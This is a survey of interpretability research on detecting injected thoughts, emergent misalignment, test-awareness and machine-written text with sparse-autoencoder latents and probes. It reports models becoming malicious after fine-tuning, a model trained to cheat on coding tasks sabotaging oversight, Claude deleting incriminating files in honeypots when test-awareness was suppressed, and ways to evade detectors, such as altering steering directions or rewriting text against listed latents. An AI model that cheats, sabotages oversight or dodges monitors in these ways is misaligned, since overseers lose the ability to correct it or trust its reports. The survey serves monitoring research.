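The base version of Gemma, trained only to predict text, reported detecting a thought in 42% of control trials and about 40% of injected ones. Because it did not reliably answer "No" in control trials, an injection had no default answer to suppress. The top gate's upside-down V was also much weaker in this version.

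Macar and colleagues traced the change through OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, OLMo still often reported an injection when there was none. These false alarms almost disappeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, but OLMo still reported some of the real injections.

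In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained the supervised version further on 5,000 pairs of answers. When they used DPO, which learns by comparing the better and worse answers in each pair, the detection rate was 14 percentage points higher in injected trials than in control trials. When they trained it only to imitate the better answers, the rate was 14 points lower in injected trials than in control trials. The subject of the training data made little difference. The researchers haven't identified how learning from comparisons produces the gates.

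Other parts of post-training seem to hide the ability. At a weaker injection strength, removing the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. At those rates, if one case in a hundred involved an injection, about 92% of the reports of an injection would be false. Training one vector and adding it to an MLP's output in every run worked better. It raised detection by 75 percentage points on 100 concepts left out of the training, without causing false alarms.

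Gemma also detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms when the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked whether anything seemed unusual. Real tampering wouldn't come with an explanation of the experiment, so the 39% is probably too high an estimate for a monitor that relies on the model's own reports.

### A general push towards "Yes"

Steering might make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, asked a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model whether it detected an injected thought and, as a control, whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. Stronger steering moved both answers from "No" towards "Yes" in nearly the same way. Godet attributes this to the model's strong initial preference for "No", which almost any disturbance weakens.

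The control trials produced no false alarms, but they involved no steering, so they don't rule out this objection. The control questions have to be asked during steering. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B and found that a general shift towards "Yes" explained the whole effect. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) makes the same criticism of yes-or-no tests.

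Larger models do better at answering control questions correctly under steering. In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B 20 such questions, including whether penguins live at the North Pole. Qwen answered "No" to 18 of them when unsteered. For 17 of those 18, it answered "Yes" less than 3% of the time when steered. Llama's results were similar.

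A question that resembles the injection prompt is a stricter control. When told that Donald Trump might be injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, Qwen agreed in up to 12–16% of steered trials, whereas it reported thoughts in its own activations in 30–60%. A bias towards agreeing with strange claims of this kind therefore explains some of the effect, but probably not most of it.

A cleaner test is to have the model say where the injection is, because a general preference for "Yes" can't help it answer correctly. Godet tried this after the first experiment, found that small models could do it, and wrote that the result "updated me quite a bit". In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to answer with the label or "none", and the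 researchers read the answer from its scores for the first output token.

The models chose the right word in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for a random choice among the ten words. One of the three models was Llama-3.1-8B, whose yes-or-no answers had seemed to be pure bias. These figures are for concepts that had worked best in an earlier calibration. The models also wrongly picked a word in 11% to 37% of trials without an injection. Random directions of the same length gave results below chance, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the success.

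Zou and colleagues also found a gate, but in attention, which consists of many parallel units called heads. Returning 32 middle-layer heads to their normal outputs made the models answer "none" more often, even when later heads still had information about the location. Macar and colleagues found no single head that mattered much. The results probably differ because Zou and colleagues injected the direction at one earlier word, so attention had to carry the evidence to the token where the answer begins.

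Zou and colleagues object that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its latents may not match the model's own units. This is a fair concern about what the individual gates and carriers mean, but it is less serious for the interventions, because they altered the MLP's real output only by the change in each latent's contribution.

### Inferring the injection from odd text

A model might also detect the injection indirectly. Steering towards bread raises the probability the model assigns to text about bread, so it assigns a lower probability to an ordinary prompt that never mentions bread. The model could use this low probability as a clue, without more direct access to its activations. Lederman and Mahowald call this probability matching.

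In one test, a steered model read a transcript of the experiment with another model and was asked whether that other model had received a thought. The transcript contained no evidence either way. If the steered model relied only on how odd the text seemed, it should have claimed an injection as often for the other model as for itself. Qwen did claim injections in the other model, but less often than in itself, and the gap reached 51 percentage points for injections at layer 25.

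Lederman and Mahowald first took the gap as evidence of direct access to internal states, but they have since lost confidence in this reading. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they asked Qwen about itself in the same long format, it also reported few of the early-layer injections. With a short prompt about another model, Qwen claimed many more injections, though often still significantly fewer than it claimed about itself. Qwen may still have some direct access, but the comparison depends too much on the prompt's wording to establish it.

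Their evidence that models detect an injection without identifying the concept has held up better. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". When steering stopped before the answer began, Qwen reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, especially after injections at later layers. Much of the correct naming seems to come from steering that continues during the answer.

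In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) stopped the steering even earlier. They injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so a trace could remain only in the stored information that attention reads from earlier tokens. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied any injection. But when they converted activations from its middle layers directly into word scores, they found a clear signal that faded in the final layers. This would fit a late default "No", although they haven't shown that the same circuit is responsible as in Gemma.

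Adding an accurate explanation of introspection to the prompt raised the reported detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. The model also picked the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine better than chance, which a general bias toward answering "Yes" can't explain. Its choices carried up to 1.05 bits of information about the right answer, out of a possible 3.17 bits. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a general anomaly signal, combined with lasting traces of the concept, could explain both results.

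In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell an injection from other anomalies. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials. When the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

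In these models, the reports are therefore closer to a signal of anomalies than of injections. Someone monitoring for tampering would need to distinguish injections from other anomalies, or users' odd prompts will cause false alarms. A natural next test is to measure Gemma's gates on prompts like those of Singh and colleagues.

### Training models to report steering

For *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa trained seven models to detect injected directions, using 500 concepts. The training examples included injected concepts, random directions and runs without any injection. On 121 new concepts, training raised Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5%. It named 71.2% of the concepts and raised no false alarms. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also trained a model to report steering. The model's sensitivity score on 100 new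 directions was 5.15, the value a standard formula gives for classifying 100 injected and 100 clean trials without error.

The trained model detected few injected directions that differed greatly from those used in training. Rivera and Africa tested Gemma 2 9B with directions computed by other methods but scaled to the same length. It detected at least 64% of injections when the new directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training directions, but at most 9% when the similarity was below 0.3. Someone could therefore evade such a detector by computing the steering direction in a different way.

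In this trained model, the changes caused by injecting different concepts gradually rotate towards one shared direction. Their average cosine similarity to it rises from about 0.2 at layer 28, where the injection happens, to 0.75 at the last layer. Adding the rotated change at the last layer reproduced the model's usual tendency to report an injection, but adding the original concept direction there did not. Removing small groups of attention heads made almost no difference.

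The training had serious side effects. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen's rate of complying with harmful requests, without any steering, rose from 1% to 23%. The trained models were more susceptible to steering partly because only coherent answers could count as successful steering. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen's answers were incoherent, while the trained model stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer the experimenters wanted.

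### What a search for latents would miss

A contrastive search on injected and normal runs would probably rank a gate among the latents *less* active in injected runs, so the search should keep both ends of the ranking, not only the latents that switch on. Taking a latent's highest value on any token could also hide a gate that is active earlier in the prompt and falls only where the answer begins. Macar and colleagues measured their latents at the prompt's last token, which avoids this problem.

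Carriers are easy to miss because each one contributes little. Suppose 100 latents each have a Cohen's d of 0.2 and vary independently. None would rank highly alone, but their sum has a d of 2, because the difference is 100 times as large as for one latent and the standard deviation is only 10 times as large. Real carriers aren't independent, and many respond only to particular concepts. The search therefore needs injections of many concepts, and combinations of latents need to be tested on concepts that weren't used to choose them.

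Ordinary ablation can also mislead when testing a gate, because it lowers the gate's activation further when the useful test is to restore it. The eight latents in the Llama study that were less active on off-topic text don't seem to be gates, since removing them made restarts rarer instead of more common.

Even a well-tested gate can't detect an injected direction on its own. It pushes towards "No" when the prompt asks about an injected thought, but in other text it may be inactive because nobody has asked a question with a negative answer. A monitor based on the gate would have to add the question about an injected thought to the conversation, then compare the gate's value with its value in normal runs of the same prompt.

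## Latents that flag misaligned, machine-written and other anomalous text

The strongest gate in Gemma becomes less active when an experimenter injects a concept, so a detector that triggers only when latents fire would miss this drop. Other anomalies also make some latents less active and others more active. When a model starts giving malicious advice, for example, activity rises in latents for villains and falls in latents for helpful explanations.

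### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice about one subject, such as car maintenance, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects too. For example, if a user asks how to make money quickly, it may suggest selling counterfeit goods. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents that they had trained on the middle layer of the base model.

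Their method, model diffing, resembles contrastive search, but it compares two versions of a model on the same prompts.

1. Run 44 open-ended questions through the original and the fine-tuned model, and average each latent's activation over the tokens.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average rose after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each of these, and keep the latents that make the original model more misaligned and the fine-tuned model less so.
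4. Read the texts on which the remaining latents fire most strongly.

Wang and colleagues ranked the latents by their average rise over nine fine-tuned models, eight trained on obviously bad advice and one on insecure code. They then used steering to narrow the 1,000 latents to ten. The most powerful of these, labelled #10 for its place in the ranking, fires most strongly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and they call it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering GPT-4o with it raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%, at a strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

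Nine latents' activations increased more than latent #10's after fine-tuning, but none of the nine was among the ten latents that best controlled misalignment. Ranking latents by this increase alone would therefore have put nine less relevant ones first.

### How well the toxic persona latent detects misalignment

The rise in latent #10's average activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. This result is partly circular, because nine of the misaligned models had determined the ranking. But the latent also separated the other eight, which were trained on subtly bad advice and had played no part in the ranking. Luck is an unlikely explanation. A random ordering of 9 aligned and 17 misaligned models has about a 1 in 3 million chance of putting all the misaligned ones on top, so fewer than one such latent would be expected among the 2.1 million.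 A shared style is more plausible, since GPT-4o wrote all the bad advice in response to similar instructions.

Tests on other material are therefore more informative. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model ignore its rules, and had another model pick out those that assign a rule-breaking persona. The highest value of latent #10 distinguished these persona prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96. It distinguished them from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93, so the latent responds to something more specific than an attempted jailbreak.

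The latent also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still at or near zero. Clear misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The latent's activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tasks, although this model scored 0% on the misalignment questions. Other tests did show a change in the model, including one for sabotaging oversight, on which it scored 46%, compared with 23% for a version trained on honest solutions.

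However, #10 missed another kind of misalignment. Models fine-tuned on human-written answers, even correct ones, sometimes gave malicious answers, but the latent activated only fairly weakly. These models also gave many garbled answers, and Wang and colleagues think their misalignment has a different cause. That would make #10 a good detector of one cause of misalignment, but not enough on its own.

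A latent can also stay elevated after most of a model's misalignment is gone. When the researchers trained the insecure-code model on correct health advice, its misalignment score fell from 17.7% to 0.5%, but the activation of latent #10 didn't return to its original level. The remaining activation could mean that the misalignment might return, or it could just cause false alarms.

In all these experiments, the researchers already had questions that revealed the bad behaviour. To see whether the search could work without those questions, they repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and three latents for sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone reading the top 100 labels would have found all four, but would still have had to test the latents' effects to know which ones mattered.

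### Assistant latents that become less active

The first analysis covered only latents whose activation rose. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) used the same SAE to study the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most. Latent #−1, which had the largest drop, fires on explanatory and instructional text on the web. In conversations, it is most active on the token just before the model's reply begins. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

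The fall in latent #−1's activation also distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Steering with this latent brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model, which no other latent achieved. But suppressing many of the latents that restored good behaviour had little effect on the original model. OpenAI interprets these results to mean that the toxic persona latent drives misalignment, while the assistant latents protect against it.

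OpenAI also speculates that adopting any new persona suppresses the default one. If so, a drop in the activation of #−1 could reveal personas that nobody thought to look for, whereas #10 can only reveal toxic ones. But the activation of #−1 would probably also drop when a user asks the model to play a pirate. Nobody appears to have tested #−1 on harmless role-play or on answers that have drifted off-topic.

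Detecting a fall in a latent's activity also requires a reference level, which the original model provided for every prompt in these experiments. A monitor with access to only the fine-tuned model would have to estimate how active the latent should be.

### Persona latents in smaller open models

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) is a partial replication with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The SAEs had 131,072 latents per layer. The experimenter averaged each model's activations at only the last token before the reply, subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and selected the 200 latents whose decoder directions were most similar to the difference.

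The experimenter chose ten of these latents per model by hand, using automatic labels and steering tests. The chosen latents included ones for an evil persona, psychological manipulation and sarcasm. Setting the ten to zero at one layer greatly reduced misaligned answers in both models without making the answers less coherent, but some misalignment remained. The post doesn't describe a comparison with ten random latents, so part of the reduction could be a general effect of disturbing the model.

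The latents also make up only a small part of the difference. The highest cosine similarity between a chosen latent and the difference was 0.14, so none of them accounts for more than about 2% of the difference's squared length.

In Llama, the ten latents also rose considerably when the model was fine-tuned on good medical advice, though less than with bad advice. A detector that flags any rise would therefore flag harmless fine-tuning too. It should compare the model with one fine-tuned on good data of the same kind, not just with the original model.

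### Latents for known and unknown names

A model can also go wrong because it lacks the facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that indicate this in Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels are imperfect because a model can correctly guess a fact about an obscure player or fail to recall one about a famous player.

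They gave each latent a separation score, which is the share of unknown names on whose last token the latent fires minus the same share for known names. If a latent fires on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known players, its score for players is 0.85. They then ranked latents by their lowest score across the four categories, so a latent that worked only for players would rank low. The same rule is useful for off-topic searches, with kinds of off-topic answer replacing kinds of name. The best latents were in the middle layers.

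The top "unknown" latent in the 2B model fires on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film "20 Angry Men". A corresponding "known" latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown latents fired more often on these titles, and the known latents less often.

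Steering showed that the latents affect behaviour. Adding the unknown latent made the 2B chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing the latent's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The control was ten random latents added at the same layer and strength. The effects were weaker in the 9B model. The dictionaries came from the base model, so here base-model latents worked in a chat model, even for a behaviour it learned later.

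The two latents carry overlapping information, but the unknown latent is easier to monitor because it fires when something is wrong. The known latent is silent in those cases, but it is also silent on almost all ordinary text, because the researchers had excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. Its silence is informative only at the last token of a name, so a monitor would have to find the names first.

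Failing to recognise a name is also different from giving a wrong answer. To predict errors, the researchers searched for latents in the Gemma 2B chat model at the last tokens before its answer, excluding refusals. The best latent predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It fires on phrases such as "remains under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information in general. Its AUROC is too low for it to be used alone, but it can be read before the model writes anything.

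### Suspicion latents in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) similarly compares an early post-training snapshot of a model with the finished version. Anthropic ran both on texts that included honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It then ranked latents by how much their average activation rose from the snapshot to the finished model.

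On one set of honeypots, a latent labelled "Fake or suspicious content" rose the most. It fires on false statements and made-up terms and makes words like "fraud" more likely. For this set, Anthropic measured only the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the rise. Latents for fictional content and machine-generated text were also among the ten that rose most on some of the tests. Two latents linked to misaligned AI personas fell, which Anthropic considers a sign of better alignment.

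The finished model never misbehaved in 100 honeypots, and its output mentioned that it might be in a test in over 80% of them. Anthropic then steered the model away from each of 14 directions related to fiction, fakery or testing. Ten were the decoder directions of latents, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts.

| Change to the model | Remarks about being tested | Misaligned actions in 100 prompts |
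|---|---|---|
| None | over 80% | 0 |
| Suppress one of the 14 chosen directions | fell in every case | 0 to 9, mostly 0 to 5 |
| Suppress one of ten random latents | fell less | 0 |

The random latents are a good control because they had the same length as the chosen latents. They make it unlikely that just any large disturbance would cause misbehaviour. Still, most of the effects are small. One or two misaligned actions in 100 prompts could be chance, and the highest figure is the best of 14 attempts at steering strengths that Anthropic had adjusted to get a visible effect. Suppression might also have made the model less careful in general. In one case, the model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually comes before such an action.

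These experiments tested whether the latents influence behaviour, but not how well they detect fake text. Measuring detection would require real emails about fraud and audits, to find out how often the suspicion latent fires on genuine documents. The same prompts produced higher values in the finished model than in the early snapshot, so a threshold chosen for one version may be wrong for the next.

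### Detecting machine-written text

The most thorough tests of a latent-based detector are on AI-written text. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded each latent's highest value at four layers. They trained a linear classifier on these values, using 610,000 documents written by people and 41 language models.

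They compared this with the usual method, which fine-tunes all of Gemma to recognise AI text, and with a classifier based on grammar and punctuation. The table shows the share of AI documents each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate. The last two columns are for collections that differ from the training data.

| Detector | Similar documents | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
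| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Latents of the fine-tuned Gemma | 98.1% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Latents of the original Gemma | 84.0% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Latents of the original Gemma, SAE adapted to the documents | 86.8% | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| The same, well-labelled latents only | 81.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Grammar and punctuation | 36.2% | 33.6% | 43.6% |

Fine-tuned Gemma was nearly perfect on familiar material but missed almost half of the AI documents in the COLING test set. The original model's latents did worse on familiar material but much better on unfamiliar material. The successful detectors all used a language model that hadn't been fine-tuned. That, rather than the latents, may be why they transferred better, because the fine-tuned model's latents transferred even worse than the fine-tuned model itself. A linear classifier on the original model's raw activations would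 show whether the SAE adds anything, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

The clearest benefit of the latents is that people can inspect them. For the detector in the fifth row, Dugan and colleagues kept only latents whose automatic labels predicted their activations with a correlation of at least 0.7. This filter had little effect on accuracy when the SAE had been adapted to the documents, but with the standard SAE it lowered the detection rate on the COLING test set from 81.8% to 61.3%.

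The inspection was most useful on a collection of peer reviews, where every trained detector was almost perfect, even the one based on grammar and punctuation. Such high accuracy suggests that the data contain an easy cue to whether a person or a model wrote each review. One latent, for double colons after bold headings, fired in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. Another, for opening square brackets, fired in 22,541 reviews by Llama and 7 by people. These quirks may be specific to particular models and prompts, so near-perfect accuracy on this collection is weak evidence that the detectors would work on reviews by other models.

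The detector for peer reviews also depends on signs of human writing. A latent for "I" at the start of a sentence fired in 78,205 human reviews and 10,209 AI ones, and removing it changed the detector's score nearly as much as removing the strongest sign of AI text. Another, for a closing bracket followed by a full stop, fired in 45,779 human reviews and 30 AI ones. A review is more likely to be AI-written if these latents don't fire, although they don't fire in many human reviews either. A linear classifier automatically accounts for this by giving these latents negative weights, but a simple count of the "AI latents" that fire would miss it.

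The researchers tested whether the labels describe what the detector uses by having a language model rewrite documents to remove one labelled property at a time. They compared the change in the detector's score with the latent's calculated importance. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for the broader collection. In an informal check, about half of the labels were too general to some degree, because they fitted text on which the latent doesn't fire.

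Readable labels also help people evade the detector. Asking a model only to make AI text sound more human changed the detector's verdict on at most 8.7% of documents. When the model received a list of the active latents, and an updated list in each of two more rounds, its rewrites changed the verdict on 60% to 100% of documents.

### Detectors that see only normal examples

All these searches used examples of the anomaly or a model that already had the problem. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without either, by describing a model's internal activity on trusted examples and flagging anything that differs too much. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many versions of this idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

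The models were fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one from another group, such as Bob. The detectors were trained only on easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used harder questions with new names of both kinds, and a good detector would give the Bob-like prompts higher scores.

SAE latents were among the inputs for Llama, in two versions. One counts the latents that fire on the test prompt but never fired on a trusted one. The other measures how far each latent's value is from its trusted average:

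score = ((z₁ − m₁) / s₁)² + ((z₂ − m₂) / s₂)² + …

Here z is a latent's value, and m and s are its average and standard deviation on trusted prompts. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between latents.

| Input, for Llama 3.1 8B | Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Distance from the nearest trusted examples, relative to their spacing | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 |
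| SAE latents | Number of newly firing latents | 0.737 |
| SAE latents | Distance formula above | 0.729 |

The latents therefore did about as well as the raw activations, and they succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, results from counting new latents had a correlation of 0.99 with results from the Mahalanobis distance on activations.

No method worked on every task. Both latent scores were almost perfect on addition, with AUROCs above 0.99, but at chance on a task about which hemisphere a city is in. The hemisphere result doesn't count against them, because Llama hadn't learned the faulty rule for that task, so there was no odd behaviour to find. But Llama had learned the rules for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors averaged only 0.49 on populations and 0.53 on sentiment. On populations, the correct answers to the trusted questions were all "true"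 and those to the harder Alice questions were all "false", so normal prompts looked unusual as well.

Some of the successes may also be less impressive than they look. Most tasks were easier in an earlier version with only two names, which suggests that detection partly relied on the name. Johnston and colleagues added more names to make this harder, but both latent scores still did slightly better on questions where the faulty rule gives the correct answer. The detectors were apparently responding to the prompt or the model's way of working, and much less to mistakes in the answer.

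Counting new latents can't detect a latent that stops firing. The distance formula can in principle, because squaring treats rises and falls alike. Suppose a latent has the same nonzero value on a fraction p of trusted prompts and is zero on the rest. On a new prompt, it adds p / (1 − p) to the score if it is zero and (1 − p) / p if it fires at that value. In a sparse dictionary p is small for most latents, so a latent that stops firing adds little to the score and the formula rarely detects it.

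| Share of trusted prompts on which the latent fires | Added by firing | Added by silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 19 |

Most latents fire on very few prompts, so newly firing ones dominate the score. This may be why the two methods gave such similar results.

To detect anomalous text from a latent's failure to fire, a monitor needs latents that fire on nearly every normal answer, such as the assistant persona latent at the start of a reply. If a latent fires on a fraction p of normal answers, an alarm triggered by its absence has a false positive rate of 1 − p, or 5% when p is 95%. The latent's highest activation over a whole answer can mask a later drop, as it can with Gemma's gate, so the monitor should take the highest activation in each stretch of about 50 tokens. This works only if the latent normally fires in every stretch.

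## Choosing between latents, linear probes and other detectors

A monitor that watches one latent computes a dot product at each token and compares it with a threshold. A linear probe does almost the same:

score = w · x + b

A linear probe gives an activation x the score w · x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, and b is a single number. A probe learns its weights from labelled examples, whereas SAE training uses no labels. The usual method, logistic regression, converts each score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

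A linear probe for one layer of Llama-3.3-70B has only 8,193 parameters, so it is far easier to train than an SAE. An SAE is worth the extra work only if its latents are better detectors than a probe or do something a probe can't.

### Probes on latents and probes on activations

In the largest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text and trained five standard kinds of classifier on these activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

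The SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the top 16 or 128 latents from a contrastive search. It was expected to help most when the training data were poor, because a classifier has less to learn from its examples if a few latents already match the concept.

Reporting the best test result from many SAEs overstates their performance, because the best result is partly luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the method for each task on separate validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both the validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test. Adding the SAE probe to the options lowers the test score from 0.90 to 0.88, because the probe is chosen for its higher validation score.

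With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Results were similar under the harder conditions.

| Condition | Range tested | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average gain |
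| Wrong labels | up to 50% of labels flipped | no average gain over logistic regression |
| Test texts unlike the training texts | 8 tasks, some with the texts translated | often worse than logistic regression |

The last row is the most worrying for off-topic detection, because real drift won't look exactly like the training examples. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. The researchers also tried dropping the latents whose labels a language model ranked as least relevant. This recovered only a small part of the performance lost on new text, so the main problem was probably that even the relevant latents covered too little.

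Newer SAE designs didn't clearly help either. Across eight designs for Gemma-2-2B, there was a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant.

One reason for these results is that an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't add information, and they lose some of what the activation contains. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation and describes a second large comparison, by Wu and colleagues, on 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

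Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team also had negative results with SAEs in 2025, when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes did better than SAE-based ones, especially on requests unlike the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

### A comparison that favoured latents

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found the opposite on safety-related tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic messages. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these values for every latent in the dictionary. On toxic messages in several languages, this classifier had an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on activations.

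But the latents came from every token, while the probe had only the activation at the last one, which may carry little trace of an insult in the middle of a long message. Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this matters. On a random subset of their tasks, SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time when both used the last token. This rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use all tokens, and fell to 8.7% when the baselines could too.

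The stronger baseline is useful in its own right. It learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = a₁(x₁ · v) + a₂(x₂ · v) + …

where x₁ is the activation at the first token and so on. The weights a₁, a₂, … are positive, add up to 1 and are larger for tokens with a larger x · q. The probe therefore learns where to look as well as what to look for. This would suit an answer that leaves the topic for only a few sentences.

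Taking the maximum of each activation entry across all tokens is a poor way to combine them, because individual entries of the residual stream have no particular meaning and their maximums are mostly noise. An earlier Anthropic comparison that slightly favoured latents used this method for its baseline.

The difference in tokens probably explains much of the disagreement, but perhaps not all, because Gallifant and colleagues used the entire dictionary, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues kept at most 128 latents. A classifier trained on latents from English text lost 15% to 20% of its F1 on Spanish, Russian or German.

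Another of their results is more encouraging for monitoring large models. Latents from the 2B Gemma model, applied to a question and its background text, predicted whether the 9B chat model would answer correctly about as well as the 9B model's own latents did. Predictions got much worse when the background text was altered. Still, a monitor may be able to run the conversation through a small model with a good open dictionary, without needing a dictionary for the large model.

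### Discovery and detection

Peng and colleagues, three of whom set out the theory of atomic features, accept the negative results but think they apply only to tasks where the researcher starts with a concept and wants to detect it, steer with it or remove it. They expect SAEs to be more useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept, for example when asking what makes people click on a headline. The answer might be a familiar concept such as surprise, but the researcher couldn't have named it in advance.

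A linear probe needs labels for a specific concept, so it can't find a concept nobody has thought to label. An SAE supplies thousands of candidates at once. For example, OpenAI's search for the cause of emergent misalignment found a "toxic persona" latent, though nobody had labelled texts for that concept beforehand.

Some of the best evidence for this distinction comes from Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, whose results were unfavourable to SAEs. One of its datasets, CoLA, consists of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The researchers noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text often fired on sentences labelled as grammatical, and that many of these sentences really were ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the models' majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them.

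Overall, this single latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the sentences with wrong labels. This is probably because logistic regression had learned some of the annotators' mistakes, while SAE training had never used their labels.

In a dataset of human and AI text, a latent that fired mainly on punctuation was surprisingly good at telling the two apart, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers later found the same problem by reading the texts that logistic regression scored highly, and concluded that SAEs weren't necessary. That's true, but the latent led them to the problem first, and many latents already have public labels.

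This suggests using a dictionary to check a probe. Suppose someone trains an off-topic probe on shuffled questions and answers, and the latents that best match its scores are about line breaks and greetings. The probe has probably learned to detect the start of an unrelated text, and it needs different training examples.

### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a newer alternative to SAEs for discovering features, which replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from, uses only the description to estimate the original activation.

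The verbalizer and the reconstructor, both copies of the model, first learn from summaries of the text that led up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstruction explains 30% to 40% of the variance. Training then continues on the reconstruction error alone. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error and gets a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. By the end of training, the reconstruction explains 60% to 80% of the variance.

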